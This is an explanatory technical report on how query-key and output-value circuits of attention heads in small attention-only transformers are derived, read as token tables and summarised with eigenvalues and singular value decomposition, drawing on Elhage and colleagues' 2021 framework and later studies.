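# Query-key and output-value circuits in toy transformers, and why they are hard to interpret

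## What does an attention head compute, and what is a toy transformer?

Most large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words and pieces of words) and, at every position, scores each token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one position to another. Each head has two separable functions. Its query-key (QK) circuit determines which earlier tokens the head reads from, and its output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head does with the information it reads.

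The division comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic analyzed models of at most two layers. Researchers in their field, mechanistic interpretability, try to turn a network's learned weights into a procedure that a person can follow, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. A 2026 review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, still uses the same vocabulary to describe transformers. Very small models were a natural place to begin because a researcher can write out both circuits of every head as matrices and look at them.

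### From token to logits

In a model with a single attention layer, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, normally of about 50,000 entries. The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one column for each entry, and the model looks up the column for each token. This lookup can be written as the product $W_E t$, where $t$ is a vector with a 1 at the token's vocabulary index and zeros elsewhere.

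The column is a list of $d_\text{model}$ numbers, and it becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream holds one vector per token. Each layer applies a linear map to the stream to get its input, does its computation, and adds the result back to the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative.

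The individual numbers in this vector have no meaning on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotate the residual stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model behaves identically. It is therefore usually a mistake to ask what the 300th entry of the stream stands for.

An embedding is the same wherever its token occurs, so the model needs another source of information about word order. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, added a vector of sine and cosine values to each embedding, with a different vector for each position. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) adds a learned vector for each position instead. The 2021 Anthropic models kept positions out of the residual stream and added the sine and cosine vectors only where a head computes its queries and keys. This keeps the OV side free of position,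 though position still affects the attention scores.

After the attention layer comes the unembedding matrix $W_U$, with one row per vocabulary entry. Multiplying it by the final state of the stream gives the logits, the model's scores for every candidate next token. For position $i$ the whole model is

$$x_i^{0} = W_E t_i, \qquad x_i^{1} = x_i^{0} + \sum_h h(x^{0})_i, \qquad \text{logits}_i = W_U\, x_i^{1},$$

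where $h(x^0)_i$ is the output of head $h$ at that position. A function called softmax, which also appears inside every head, then turns the logits into probabilities.

### One head, step by step

Vectors are columns throughout this report, as in Elhage and colleagues, so a matrix acts on whatever is to its right. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses row vectors, so all its products are in the opposite order.

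The head reads from source positions $j$ and writes its output to a destination position $i$. It first applies linear maps to the residual stream to get a short query vector at the destination and short key and value vectors at each source.

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

Each has $d_\text{head}$ entries, far fewer than the stream; 64 is a common size. The attention score of the pair is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length:

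$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^T k_j}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}}$$

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_\text{head}$. Very large scores make the softmax's gradients almost vanish, and training stalls. The divisor, $\sqrt{d_\text{head}}$, is 8 for a head of dimension 64. Since it is a constant, we can absorb it into $W_Q$ and omit it from the formulas from here on.

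A language model that predicts the next token must not see that token in advance. The causal mask takes care of this by setting the score to minus infinity for every source that comes after the destination. Then the softmax turns the remaining scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The weights are positive and sum to one for each destination. Together they form the attention pattern, a square table with a row for every destination and zeros above the diagonal.

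Suppose the destination is the third token of a text, and its scores with the first, second and third tokens are 2, 0 and 0. (A token may attend to itself.) The exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 9.39, gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the first score were 4 instead of 2, its weight would be about 0.96, so modest differences in score can make a head put almost all its weight on one token. If there is a fourth token, the mask gives it a weight of exactly zero.

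Because the attention weights must sum to one, a head always attends to something. Elhage and colleagues observed that when no token matches, a head sometimes attends to a resting position where the value vector is small, so the head moves little information. A large weight in an attention pattern may therefore have little effect on the head's output. To account for this, the researchers also plotted patterns with each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector at the source position.

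Two steps remain. The head takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps this sum back up to the width of the residual stream:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

In the example, the sum is $0.79\,v_1 + 0.11\,v_2 + 0.11\,v_3$. In the last step, the model multiplies this vector by $W_O$ and adds the result to the stream at the third position.

### Heads add up

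An attention layer contains several heads, each with its own four matrices. Vaswani and colleagues describe the last step differently: they stack the weighted sums from all the heads into one long vector and multiply it by a single large output matrix. This makes it look as if the heads mix. They do not. Cut the large matrix into blocks of columns, one block per head, and the product falls apart into a sum:

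$$\left[\,W_O^{1}\;\; W_O^{2}\;\cdots\,\right]\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ r^{2}\\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^{1} r^{1} + W_O^{2} r^{2} + \cdots$$

Here $r^h$ is the weighted sum of values from head $h$. The stacked version suits graphics processors, which run one big multiplication faster than a dozen small ones. The sum is better for understanding the model, since it shows that the heads in a layer run in parallel and don't use each other's output.

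The unembedding is also linear, so, as Ferrando and colleagues set out, each logit is a sum of separate contributions, one from the token's own embedding and one from every component that has written to the stream. A researcher can therefore calculate exactly how much a given head added to the logit for "Paris", though in a model with layer normalisation the scaling factor must be fixed first.

### Four matrices, two products

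Write the query and key back in terms of the residual stream and the score becomes

$$q_i^T k_j = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, x_j = x_i^T\, W_{QK}\, x_j .$$

The same substitution in the output gives

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

The four matrices appear only in the products $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, so two heads with the same products compute the same function even if their individual weights differ. Many sets of weights give the same products. For example, for any invertible $d_\text{head} \times d_\text{head}$ matrix $R$, replacing $W_K$ with $R W_K$ and $W_Q$ with $(R^{-1})^T W_Q$ changes the keys and queries but leaves $W_{QK}$ unchanged. The individual entries of a key vector therefore have no fixed meaning, which is the main reason for studying the products.

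Both products are $d_\text{model}$ by $d_\text{model}$ matrices, but their rank, the number of independent directions they can produce, is at most $d_\text{head}$. With a stream of 768 dimensions and a head of 64, $W_{OV}$ has 589,824 entries, but everything it moves first passes through a value vector of 64 numbers. At least 704 independent directions of the stream therefore map to zero, and the head moves nothing that lies along them. Because each head writes to at most 64 dimensions of the stream, two heads can easily write to parts that do not overlap. The multiplied-out matrices are for analysis only, since running a model with them would be what Elhage and colleagues call "horribly inefficient".

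A head's computation separates into two parts. $W_{QK}$ affects the output only through the attention weights $A_{ij}$, which mix positions. $W_{OV}$ transforms the vector at each position in the same way, whatever the attention weights are, so the transformation and the mixing can be done in either order. Leaving layer normalisation aside, all the non-linearity of an attention-only model comes from computing the attention weights, so if these are fixed, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens. Including the embedding and unembedding matrices extends the two products into full circuits, one from tokens to attention scores and the other from tokens to logits.

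### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives as examples that a text is Python code, or that a token is the last one in the phrase "Eiffel Tower". Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and that the feature's strength is how far the activation vector extends in that direction.

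Superposition means that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be orthogonal, so reading one feature also picks up a little of others. This happens in small models too, because a 768-dimensional residual stream has room for only 768 orthogonal directions, far fewer than the 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary.

### What a toy transformer leaves out

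In a standard transformer, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer follows each attention layer. It works on each position separately, mapping the stream to a vector typically four times as long, applying a non-linear function to each entry, and mapping the result back to the original length. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, has 96 such pairs of layers.

Most of this research uses attention-only toy transformers, which consist of an embedding, one or two attention layers and an unembedding. One reason for omitting MLP layers is that, without their non-linear function, one can multiply matrices all the way from the tokens to the logits. Elhage and colleagues also acknowledged that they had made much less headway with MLP layers, and called the omission "a major weakness of our work".

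Leaving out the MLP layers is a large omission, because they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many heads also interact with MLP layers, so one can understand less than the remaining third from attention alone. Attention-only models are also poor at predicting text, and nobody deploys them. But they give a clear view of how information moves between positions, which attention handles and MLP layers do not. The simplification seems reasonable for a first attempt, provided one remembers that MLP layers may feed into the same circuit in a larger model.

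Two further simplifications matter less. One is leaving out biases, the constants that a layer adds to its result. They can be reproduced exactly by giving the stream an extra entry that always equals 1. Some full-sized models, including Llama and PaLM, have no biases in their attention matrices, as Ferrando and colleagues note.

Before a layer reads the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Everything except the division folds into the neighbouring weights. The division leaves a factor that varies from one vector to the next. The 2021 Anthropic models used layer normalisation, but the equations omit it, so they describe the trained models up to that varying factor.

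Toy transformers vary widely in size. The Anthropic models had zero, one or two layers, typically with 12 heads of dimension 64 and a residual stream of dimension 768, and they handled texts of up to 2,048 tokens. One had 32 heads of dimension 128 and a residual stream of dimension 4,096. At the typical size, an attention layer has about 2.4 million weights, and the embedding matrix has about 38 million for a vocabulary of 50,000. These models were trained on ordinary text, so their circuits deal with real, messy language.

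At the other extreme, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) describes a model with a vocabulary of six names and two markers, an eight-dimensional residual stream, and no MLP layers or layer normalisation. The model learned a single task, a simplified version of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Every training batch contained all 60 possible inputs. Each QK or OV matrix has only 64 entries.

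Adhikari argues that such constrained training removes the confusions of natural language and exposes the minimal mechanism, and a one-layer model with two heads does solve the task perfectly. But its mechanism is simpler than the chain of heads that earlier researchers traced for the same task in GPT-2 small. Adhikari's explanation is that a broadly trained model has to use the same weights for many tasks, which may make its circuits more complicated than any one task requires. If so, a fully understood toy circuit can show what attention is able to do without showing how a large model does the same task.

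## How are the two circuits read from the weights of a one-layer model?

The products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ act on residual stream vectors, whose individual entries have no meaning. To make the products readable, Elhage and colleagues extended them so that each row and column stands for a token. They began with a model that has no attention layer.

### The zero-layer model

A zero-layer transformer embeds each token and unembeds it immediately:

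$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i$$

No information moves between positions, so the prediction can depend only on the present token. Such a model can at best learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token directly follows each other token. In an example from Quanta Magazine (2022), "grass" is the word that most often follows "green" in the training text, so a bigram model predicts "grass" after "green".

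The matrix $W_U W_E$ is a table with one column for each current token and one row for each candidate next token. Ideally, the entry in column $b$ and row $c$ would be the log probability that $c$ follows $b$. Adding the same constant to a whole column makes no difference, because the softmax cancels it. The table has 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns but a rank of at most 768, so it can only approximate the true log probabilities. The unembedding should not simply reverse the embedding, because the table would then be the identity matrix and the model would predict that every token repeats itself.

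Adhikari used a zero-layer model as a baseline for the name-completion task. The last token before the answer is always the same marker, which doesn't indicate the correct name, so the model gave each of the six names a probability of about one sixth.

### Expanding the product into paths

With one attention layer, the logits are $W_U$ times the sum of the embedding and the heads' outputs. Writing each head's output in terms of its OV matrix gives

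$$\text{logits}_i = W_U\Big(W_E t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\, W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j\Big).$$

Now multiply out the bracket:

$$\text{logits}_i = \underbrace{W_U W_E\, t_i}_{\text{direct path}} \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\; \underbrace{W_U W^h_{OV} W_E}_{\text{OV circuit}}\; t_j$$

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. It turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term for each route from the tokens to the logits. For a one-layer model with 12 heads, the sum has 13 terms, which can be studied separately and then added up. Elhage and colleagues credit Dong and colleagues with deriving the same structure earlier.

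The direct path has the same form as the zero-layer model. It carries a token's embedding straight to the unembedding, so it can contribute only bigram statistics. Its values differ from a zero-layer model's because the heads also supply some of the bigram statistics, and the direct path supplies only the rest. In the Anthropic models, it often seemed to hold pairs that general grammatical rules don't predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

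Layer normalisation complicates this slightly. In a one-layer model the attention heads read only embeddings, so the researchers could normalise every column of the embedding matrix in advance and then ignore layer normalisation when they looked at the heads.

### Two token tables for each head

The attention weights $A^h_{ij}$ also come from tokens. In the first layer, the residual stream at position $i$ is just $W_E t_i$, so the attention score becomes

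$$s_{ij} = t_i^T \left(W_E^T W_{QK} W_E\right) t_j .$$

The matrix in brackets is the QK circuit. Because $t_i$ and $t_j$ each contain a single 1, multiplying the matrix by them selects the entry in the row of the destination token and the column of the source token. That entry is the attention score for the pair, ignoring position.

The OV circuit $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ also has a column for each source token, but its rows stand for candidate next tokens. The entry in column $a$ and row $c$ is the amount the head would add to the logit of $c$ if it put all its attention on $a$. If it puts 30% of its attention there, it adds 30% of that amount.

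The QK circuit relates the source token to the destination token, and the OV circuit relates the source token to the output token, so neither table includes all three. For a given attention weight on a source token, the head's effect on the logits does not depend on the destination token.

### Freezing the attention pattern

A head always uses both circuits, but Elhage and colleagues justify studying them separately with a thought experiment in which the model runs twice on the same text. The first run records every head's attention pattern, and the second uses the recorded patterns instead of calculating them. The logits in the second run are then a linear function of the tokens.

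Take the head from the earlier example, which gives three tokens the weights 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. With these weights frozen, its contribution to the logits at the third position is

$$0.79\,\mathrm{OV}[\,\cdot\,,t_1] + 0.11\,\mathrm{OV}[\,\cdot\,,t_2] + 0.11\,\mathrm{OV}[\,\cdot\,,t_3],$$

where $\mathrm{OV}[\,\cdot\,t_1]$ is the OV circuit's column for the first token. If we replace the first token, we replace its column and leave everything else alone. In the real model, the replacement would also change the first token's attention score, and the softmax would then change all three weights.

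Freezing attention means recording every head's attention weights on one text and holding them fixed. This removes the QK circuit and the softmax from the calculation, but the direct path and the OV circuits still respond when a token changes. On the recorded text, the frozen model gives exactly the same logits as the real one. When a token changes, it gives only the part of the effect that doesn't come from changes in the attention weights.

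### Skip-trigrams

A QK entry and an OV entry for the same source token together form a skip-trigram. This is a pattern of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier source token A and the current destination token B change the logit of C as the next token. The dots stand for any number of tokens in between.

To find such patterns, the researchers picked a source token and looked for the largest entries in its column of each circuit. The online study notes *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* describe one of their examples, in which the source token is "perfect". In one head's QK circuit, the largest entries are for the destination tokens "are", "looks", "is" and "provides". In its OV circuit, the largest entry is for the output "perfect" itself, followed by smaller entries for "super", "absolute" and "pure". If "perfect" has appeared earlier in a text, this head therefore makes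 it more likely to appear again after a later "looks".

Other large entries reflect the model's training on code and web pages as well as prose. Schoeninger (2023), in reading notes for the software project Oxen.ai, lists several that Elhage and colleagues selected:

| Source | Destination | Raised outputs | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `open` | `,` | `rb`, `wb`, `r`, `w` | Python, opening a file in a given mode |
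| line break and two tabs | line break and one tab | `else`, `elif`, `except` | Python, at the end of an indented block |
| `<tbody>` | `<` | `td` | HTML tables |
| back | and | forth | English |
| past | and | present | English |

Some entries are hard to understand without outside knowledge. For example, an earlier "Israel" and a present "K" raise the logit of "nes", because "Knes" begins "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing a puzzling skip-trigram into a search engine and looking at the suggested completions.

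### What the heads had learned

Most heads in the one-layer models (10 out of 12, by an eigenvalue statistic) used much of their capacity for copying. In the OV circuit of such a head, a source token raises its own logit most and the logits of similar tokens somewhat less. The QK circuit makes the head attend to a source token mainly from positions where that token could plausibly come next, which limits where the copying happens. For example, "perfect" can follow "looks", so the head attends from "looks" back to "perfect".

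This is a crude form of in-context learning, meaning that the model adapts its predictions to the text it has been given. It fails when a plausible pair of words is wrong in context. In an invented example from the study notes, "Seeing the dog panting, we all agreed it was a hot …", a copying head would make "dog" a more likely next word because "hot dog" is a common pair. The direct path or another head may prevent the mistake.

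Copying can also fail to single out one answer. Adhikari found that a one-layer model with a single head assigned a probability of about 0.5 to each of the two names in the prompt. The last marker attends about equally to the two names in the first clause, and in the OV circuit each name strongly raises its own logit and slightly lowers the other names' logits. Averaging the two contributions gives the names similar logits, so the model doesn't favor the correct one.

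Many patterns in the Anthropic models depend on how the tokenizer cuts up text. It normally joins a space to the word that follows, so " Ralph" is one token. At the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark, the name has no space before it and splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads partly specialise in handling these splits. They attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

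The Python pattern for `else` has a similar origin, since the tokenizer merges a line break and the tabs after it into one token that shows the indentation. In LaTeX, a typesetting language, commands begin with a backslash. The tokenizer doesn't join the backslash to the word after it, so a token ending in a backslash must be followed by a command name. If "lambda" had appeared earlier in the text, one head made it more likely after a backslash. Another head did the same for "nbsp", the HTML code for a non-breaking space, after an ampersand. A different tokenizer would probably have led to different skip-trigrams, even on the same training text.

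### Heads that attend by position

A few heads in the one-layer models attend mainly based on distance. Elhage and colleagues show one that attends to either the current token or the previous one. The QK circuit written in terms of tokens cannot explain this pattern because it does not include positions.

With the position vectors $p_i$ that the Anthropic models add for queries and keys, the full score is

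$$(W_E t_i + p_i)^T\, W_{QK}\, (W_E t_j + p_j).$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms. One is the QK circuit, two mix a token with a position, and the last, $p_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j$, depends on positions alone. In a positional head, this last term dominates.

To see how it can pick out the previous token, take one sine and cosine pair from the position vector, $p_j = (\cos \omega j, \sin \omega j)$. Moving one position forward rotates this pair by the angle $\omega$. If $W_{QK}$ applies the same rotation to the source, the last term becomes

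$$p_i^T R_\omega\, p_j = \cos\big(\omega (i - j - 1)\big),$$

which is largest when $j = i-1$. One cosine repeats its peak at regular intervals, but a sum over many frequencies has a single high peak at the right distance. Rotating by $\omega k$ instead selects the token $k$ positions back.

### Why "keep in mind" also produces "keep in bay"

For a source $a$, destination $b$ and output $c$, the head's contribution has the form

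$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c),$$

where $f_1$ is the attention weight and $f_2$ is the OV entry. This treats the weight as depending on only two tokens. In fact all the tokens in a text compete for attention, which is the basis of an objection that one-layer models are not really sets of skip-trigrams. But the simplified form is enough to explain a common error.

English has the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Suppose one head handles both. Let it put a weight of 0.6 on "keep" when the present token is "in", and 0.4 when it is "at". In the OV circuit, let "keep" have an entry of 4 for "mind" and 3 for "bay". These numbers are invented, as are those for the direct path:

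| Continuation | Head | Direct path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in mind | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 | +1 | 3.4 |
| keep … in bay | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | −2 | −0.2 |
| keep … at bay | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | +1 | 2.2 |
| keep … at mind | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | −2 | −0.4 |

Attention weights are never negative, so a head that raises "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise it after "keep … in" if it attends to "keep" there. In the head's column, the ratio of "mind" to "bay" is 4 to 3 in both contexts, because the destination token affects only the attention weight. On its own, the head therefore favours "mind" even after "keep … at".

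The direct path can help because it depends on the destination and output tokens, which the head cannot relate to each other. In the example, it favours "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", and adding it gives the right order in both contexts. After "keep … in", "mind" leads by 3.6 logits, so it is about 37 times as likely as "bay". After "keep … at", "bay" leads by 2.6 logits and is about 13 times as likely as "mind".

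The correction is only partial, because the head still adds 1.8 to "bay" after "keep … in" and the direct path only lowers the level "bay" starts from. The direct path also does not depend on whether "keep" is in the text, so it lowers "bay" after every "in", including where "bay" would fit. Using two heads would be more precise. One would attend from "in" to "keep" and raise "mind", and the other would attend from "at" to "keep" and raise "bay". But a 12-head model does not have enough heads to do this for every such pair of phrases.

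Elhage and colleagues call these errors bugs and say they found them often, although they chose which examples to print based on interest. They think the factored form probably benefits the model overall despite the bugs. They did not measure how much the bugs reduce prediction accuracy, so it is hard to say how serious they are.

A single head can store several facts by adding simple contributions from each token. In *Paying Attention to Facts*, Wong (2025) constructed by hand a head that stores where three people were born and where they live. Astrid was born in Singapore and lives in Malaysia, Bernard was born and lives in Singapore, and Colin was born and lives in Malaysia. Each input has two tokens, a name and a relation, and the head attends equally to both. In its OV circuit, "Bernard" adds 4 to Singapore, "Colin" adds 4 to Malaysia, and "Astrid" adds nothing. "Born in" adds 2 to Singapore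 and "lives in" adds 2 to Malaysia.

For "Astrid born in", the head halves these contributions and gives Singapore 1 and Malaysia 0. For "Colin born in", it gives Malaysia 2 and Singapore 1, so Colin's entry outweighs the entry for "born in". The head gets all six facts right. The contribution of "born in" acts like the direct path in the "keep" example, since it depends only on the present token and the output.

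Now suppose Bernard was born in Malaysia and lives in Singapore. Astrid's facts require "born in" to favour Singapore more than "lives in" does, and Bernard's require the opposite. No OV entries can satisfy both while the attention is equal, and the direct path cannot help because it does not depend on the name. The QK circuit would have to make the attention weights differ between combinations of name and phrase.

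Wong's example also shows that the tables can be hard to interpret. The OV circuit encodes both birthplaces and homes, but it does not look like a list of either. Wong expects a trained model to spread the parts of a fact over several heads and the direct path.

Wong also trained very small one-layer models on random databases of up to 200 facts, in 3,947 pairings of model and database. Larger value vectors improved memorisation more than larger query and key vectors did. This fits the circuits' roles, since the OV circuit has to store the content of the facts. However, each question had only two tokens to attend to, so the QK circuit had less selecting to do than it would in ordinary text.

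### Is the one-layer model fully understood?

Elhage and colleagues wrote that whether they understood even this simplest kind of transformer depends on what "fully understood" means. They thought they understood it as one might understand a giant linear regression after looking at its weights, or a large database after learning what it means to query it. The algorithm was no longer mysterious to them, but there was "far too much there for one to hold the model in their head".

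Each expanded table has about 2.5 billion entries. A 12-head model has 25 tables, two for each head and one for the direct path, so roughly 79 million weights expand into about 62.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare the model to a compressed version of the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, an imagined room in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing the language. Expanding the weights leaves the researcher with "a giant pile of cards".

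The entries can also be misleading when read individually, like the weights of a regression with correlated inputs. A head may have a zero entry for a useful pattern because another head already supplies it, so a zero in one head's table does not show that the model lacks the pattern. Each prediction depends on many entries. At the end of a full text of 2,048 tokens, each logit is the sum of one direct-path entry and 24,576 weighted OV entries, one for each head and source position.

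## How can a matrix with billions of entries be summarised and shown?

The 2.5 billion entries in each expanded table are far from independent. The OV circuit, for example, is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W_U W_{OV} W_E = \underbrace{(W_U W_O)}_{50{,}000\times 64}\;\underbrace{(W_V W_E)}_{64\times 50{,}000}$$

Each factor has 3.2 million entries, so the whole table can be computed from about 6.4 million numbers. The same count holds for the QK circuit. At four bytes per number, the factors take up about 26 megabytes and the full table 10 gigabytes. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping the factors separate wherever possible, since a researcher can compute any row or column from them when needed.

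That solves the storage problem, but 6.4 million numbers are still too many to read. Researchers have to plot the table, list parts of it or reduce it to a few statistics.

### Heat maps, top entries and chosen examples

A heat map can show broad structure, such as a diagonal stripe where tokens raise their own logits. But in a plot 1,000 pixels wide and high, each pixel has to represent 2,500 entries. If the software averages them, a single entry of 10 among zeros becomes 0.004 and disappears. Even the diagonal stripe fades to a fiftieth of its strength. The visible pattern also depends on the order of the tokens. For example, French words form a block only if someone has put them next to each other.

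A table of the 1,000 largest entries shows their individual values but covers only 0.00004% of the circuit. Some entries will be large whatever the model has learned. The largest of 2.5 billion independent draws from a normal distribution is typically about six standard deviations above the mean. The entries of a low-rank matrix are not independent, so a fairer comparison is with the same matrix from an untrained model. A large entry may also have little effect on the model's predictions, because its two tokens rarely occur in the same text.

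Hand-picked examples are the easiest to understand, but they show only that a pattern exists in the weights, not how common it is. In their skip-trigram displays, Elhage and colleagues put an ellipsis wherever they skipped a top entry. They also published full lists of the largest entries for several models, which readers can compare with the examples.

Ranking destination tokens for a fixed source has a subtler problem, because the softmax compares sources for a fixed destination. Suppose the score for attending to "perfect" is 5 from "looks" and 4 from "is", so "looks" ranks first. If each has only one other token to attend to, with a score of 7 for "looks" and 1 for "is", then the attention weight on "perfect" is about 0.12 from "looks" and 0.95 from "is". Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that QK entries are not comparable between queries and knew of no clearly right way to normalise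 them.

### Eigenvalues as a test for copying

Most of all, they wanted to detect copying automatically. A copying head maps a token to itself, which suggests looking at eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector $v$ that $M$ only rescales, so $Mv = \lambda v$, where the factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue.

For an OV circuit, an eigenvector $v$ is a weighted combination of tokens. If its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. Eigenvectors usually have both positive and negative entries, which separate tokens into two opposed sets, such as singular and plural words. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to tokens in one set raises the logits of that set and lowers those of the other.

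A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many are complex. Elhage and colleagues found roughly this distribution in OV circuits with untrained weights, so a large surplus of positive eigenvalues is unlikely to be an accident. A common way to reduce the eigenvalues to one score is

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|},$$

which is 1 if all the non-zero eigenvalues are positive, −1 if they are all negative, and near 0 for a random matrix. Complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, so their imaginary parts cancel in the sum. The count of 10 copying heads out of 12 in the one-layer model rests on the eigenvalues, and the researchers reached the same view when they inspected the expanded weights by hand.

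The calculation is cheap because of the identity $\lambda(AB) = \lambda(BA)$. Let $A = W_U W_O$ and $B = W_V W_E$, so that $AB$ is the full OV circuit. Suppose $ABv = \lambda v$ with $\lambda$ not zero. Multiplying both sides by $B$ gives

$$BA\,(Bv) = \lambda\,(Bv).$$

The vector $Bv$ cannot be zero, because then $ABv$ would be zero too. So $\lambda$ is also an eigenvalue of $BA$, which is only a 64-by-64 matrix. The other 49,936 eigenvalues of the large matrix are all zero. Swapping $A$ and $B$ does not preserve the overall size of their product. A software library that wrongly used the swap to calculate this size spoiled one diagram in the 2021 paper.

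Even a perfect score doesn't prove that a head copies every token. Here is an OV circuit for two tokens, with a column for each source and a row for each output:

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 2\\ -3 & 4\end{bmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 - 3\lambda + 2 = 0$, so they are 1 and 2, and the score is 1. Yet the first column shows that the first token lowers its own logit by 1.

This happens because the eigenvectors, $(1,1)$ and $(2,3)$, are only 11 degrees apart. Writing the first token in terms of them requires subtraction: $(1,0) = 3\,(1,1) - (2,3)$. The matrix leaves the first term unchanged and doubles the second, which gives $3\,(1,1) - 2\,(2,3) = (-1,-3)$.

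If these two tokens were the whole vocabulary, the first would still gain probability, because it lowers the other token's logit by more than its own. But if the vocabulary also had thousands of tokens whose logits stayed the same, the first token would lose probability. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence that a head copies on average, but not as proof that it copies in every sense.

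### The diagonal, the trace and the rank of a token's own logit

The diagonal of the OV circuit gives each token's effect on its own logit, so it shows the −1 in the example. Most diagonal entries were positive in the one-layer models, but a positive entry need not mean copying. A head that adds 5 to every logit whenever it attends to "the" has a positive diagonal entry for "the" but no effect on the prediction, because the softmax cancels the constant. Subtracting each column's mean before reading the diagonal removes this problem.

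The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. A few tokens can dominate it. If 1,000 tokens raise their own logits by 50 and the other 49,000 lower theirs by 1, the trace is positive even though 98% of tokens do the opposite of copying.

Another measure is how often a token raises its own logit more than any other, or has it among the few it raises most. The looser version allows for cases where the same word with different capitalisation or a missing space ranks higher. Ranks do not change when a constant is added to a column, which is an advantage over the diagonal. But they ignore size, so a head with tiny entries can still count as copying.

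All these measures suggested copying in the Anthropic models, but they partly measure the same thing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. It is also unclear what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy the gender, number or tense of nearby words rather than individual tokens. This helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms.

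### Singular value decomposition

Eigenvectors suit copying because they compare a vector with itself. Singular value decomposition (SVD) lets the input and output directions differ, so it can describe any linear map. For one head,

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^T .$$

Each term takes the source vector's component along $v_k$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_k$, and writes the result along $u_k$. The $v_k$ are orthogonal to each other, and so are the $u_k$, so neither set contains the near-parallel directions that caused the problem above.

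In the two-token example, the singular values are about 5.46 and 0.37, so one term accounts for most of the matrix. This term reads along $(-0.58, 0.82)$ and writes along $(0.40, 0.91)$, so it raises both logits when the head attends to the second token and lowers both when it attends to the first, which the eigenvalue score did not show.

Researchers began reading GPT-2's OV matrices this way in 2022, multiplying the singular vectors by the unembedding and listing the top tokens for each. In later layers of GPT-2 medium, many lists had a clear theme, such as fire or animals, but the first list often contained just common words. The QK matrices gave much less readable results. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) used the same method to study individual heads in GPT-2 and the larger Pythia-6.9B.

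However, a readable list is only suggestive. If two singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate their vectors into each other, so the individual directions mean little. SVD also returns at most 64 pairs of directions for such a head, even if the head uses more features.

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied whether the directions correspond to anything the model uses. Their toy model had 20 known features in 10 dimensions, and they trained one head to attend when the query token had one particular feature and the key token had another. The trained QK matrix had a single large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors lined up with the two features. They also proved that, under their training assumptions, the alignment is exact if the features spread evenly in all directions.

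Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory. If singular vectors match features, a few terms of the SVD should account for most of the difference between an attended token's score and the average score of the others. In the heads they examined in Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, a few terms were no longer enough.

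The largest contributions often came from the smallest singular values. This is a problem for any summary that keeps only the few largest, because a small singular value can matter a great deal if the activations extend far along its direction. The test supports the theory but does not identify the features. Most of the toy experiments covered heads with fewer relevant features than dimensions.

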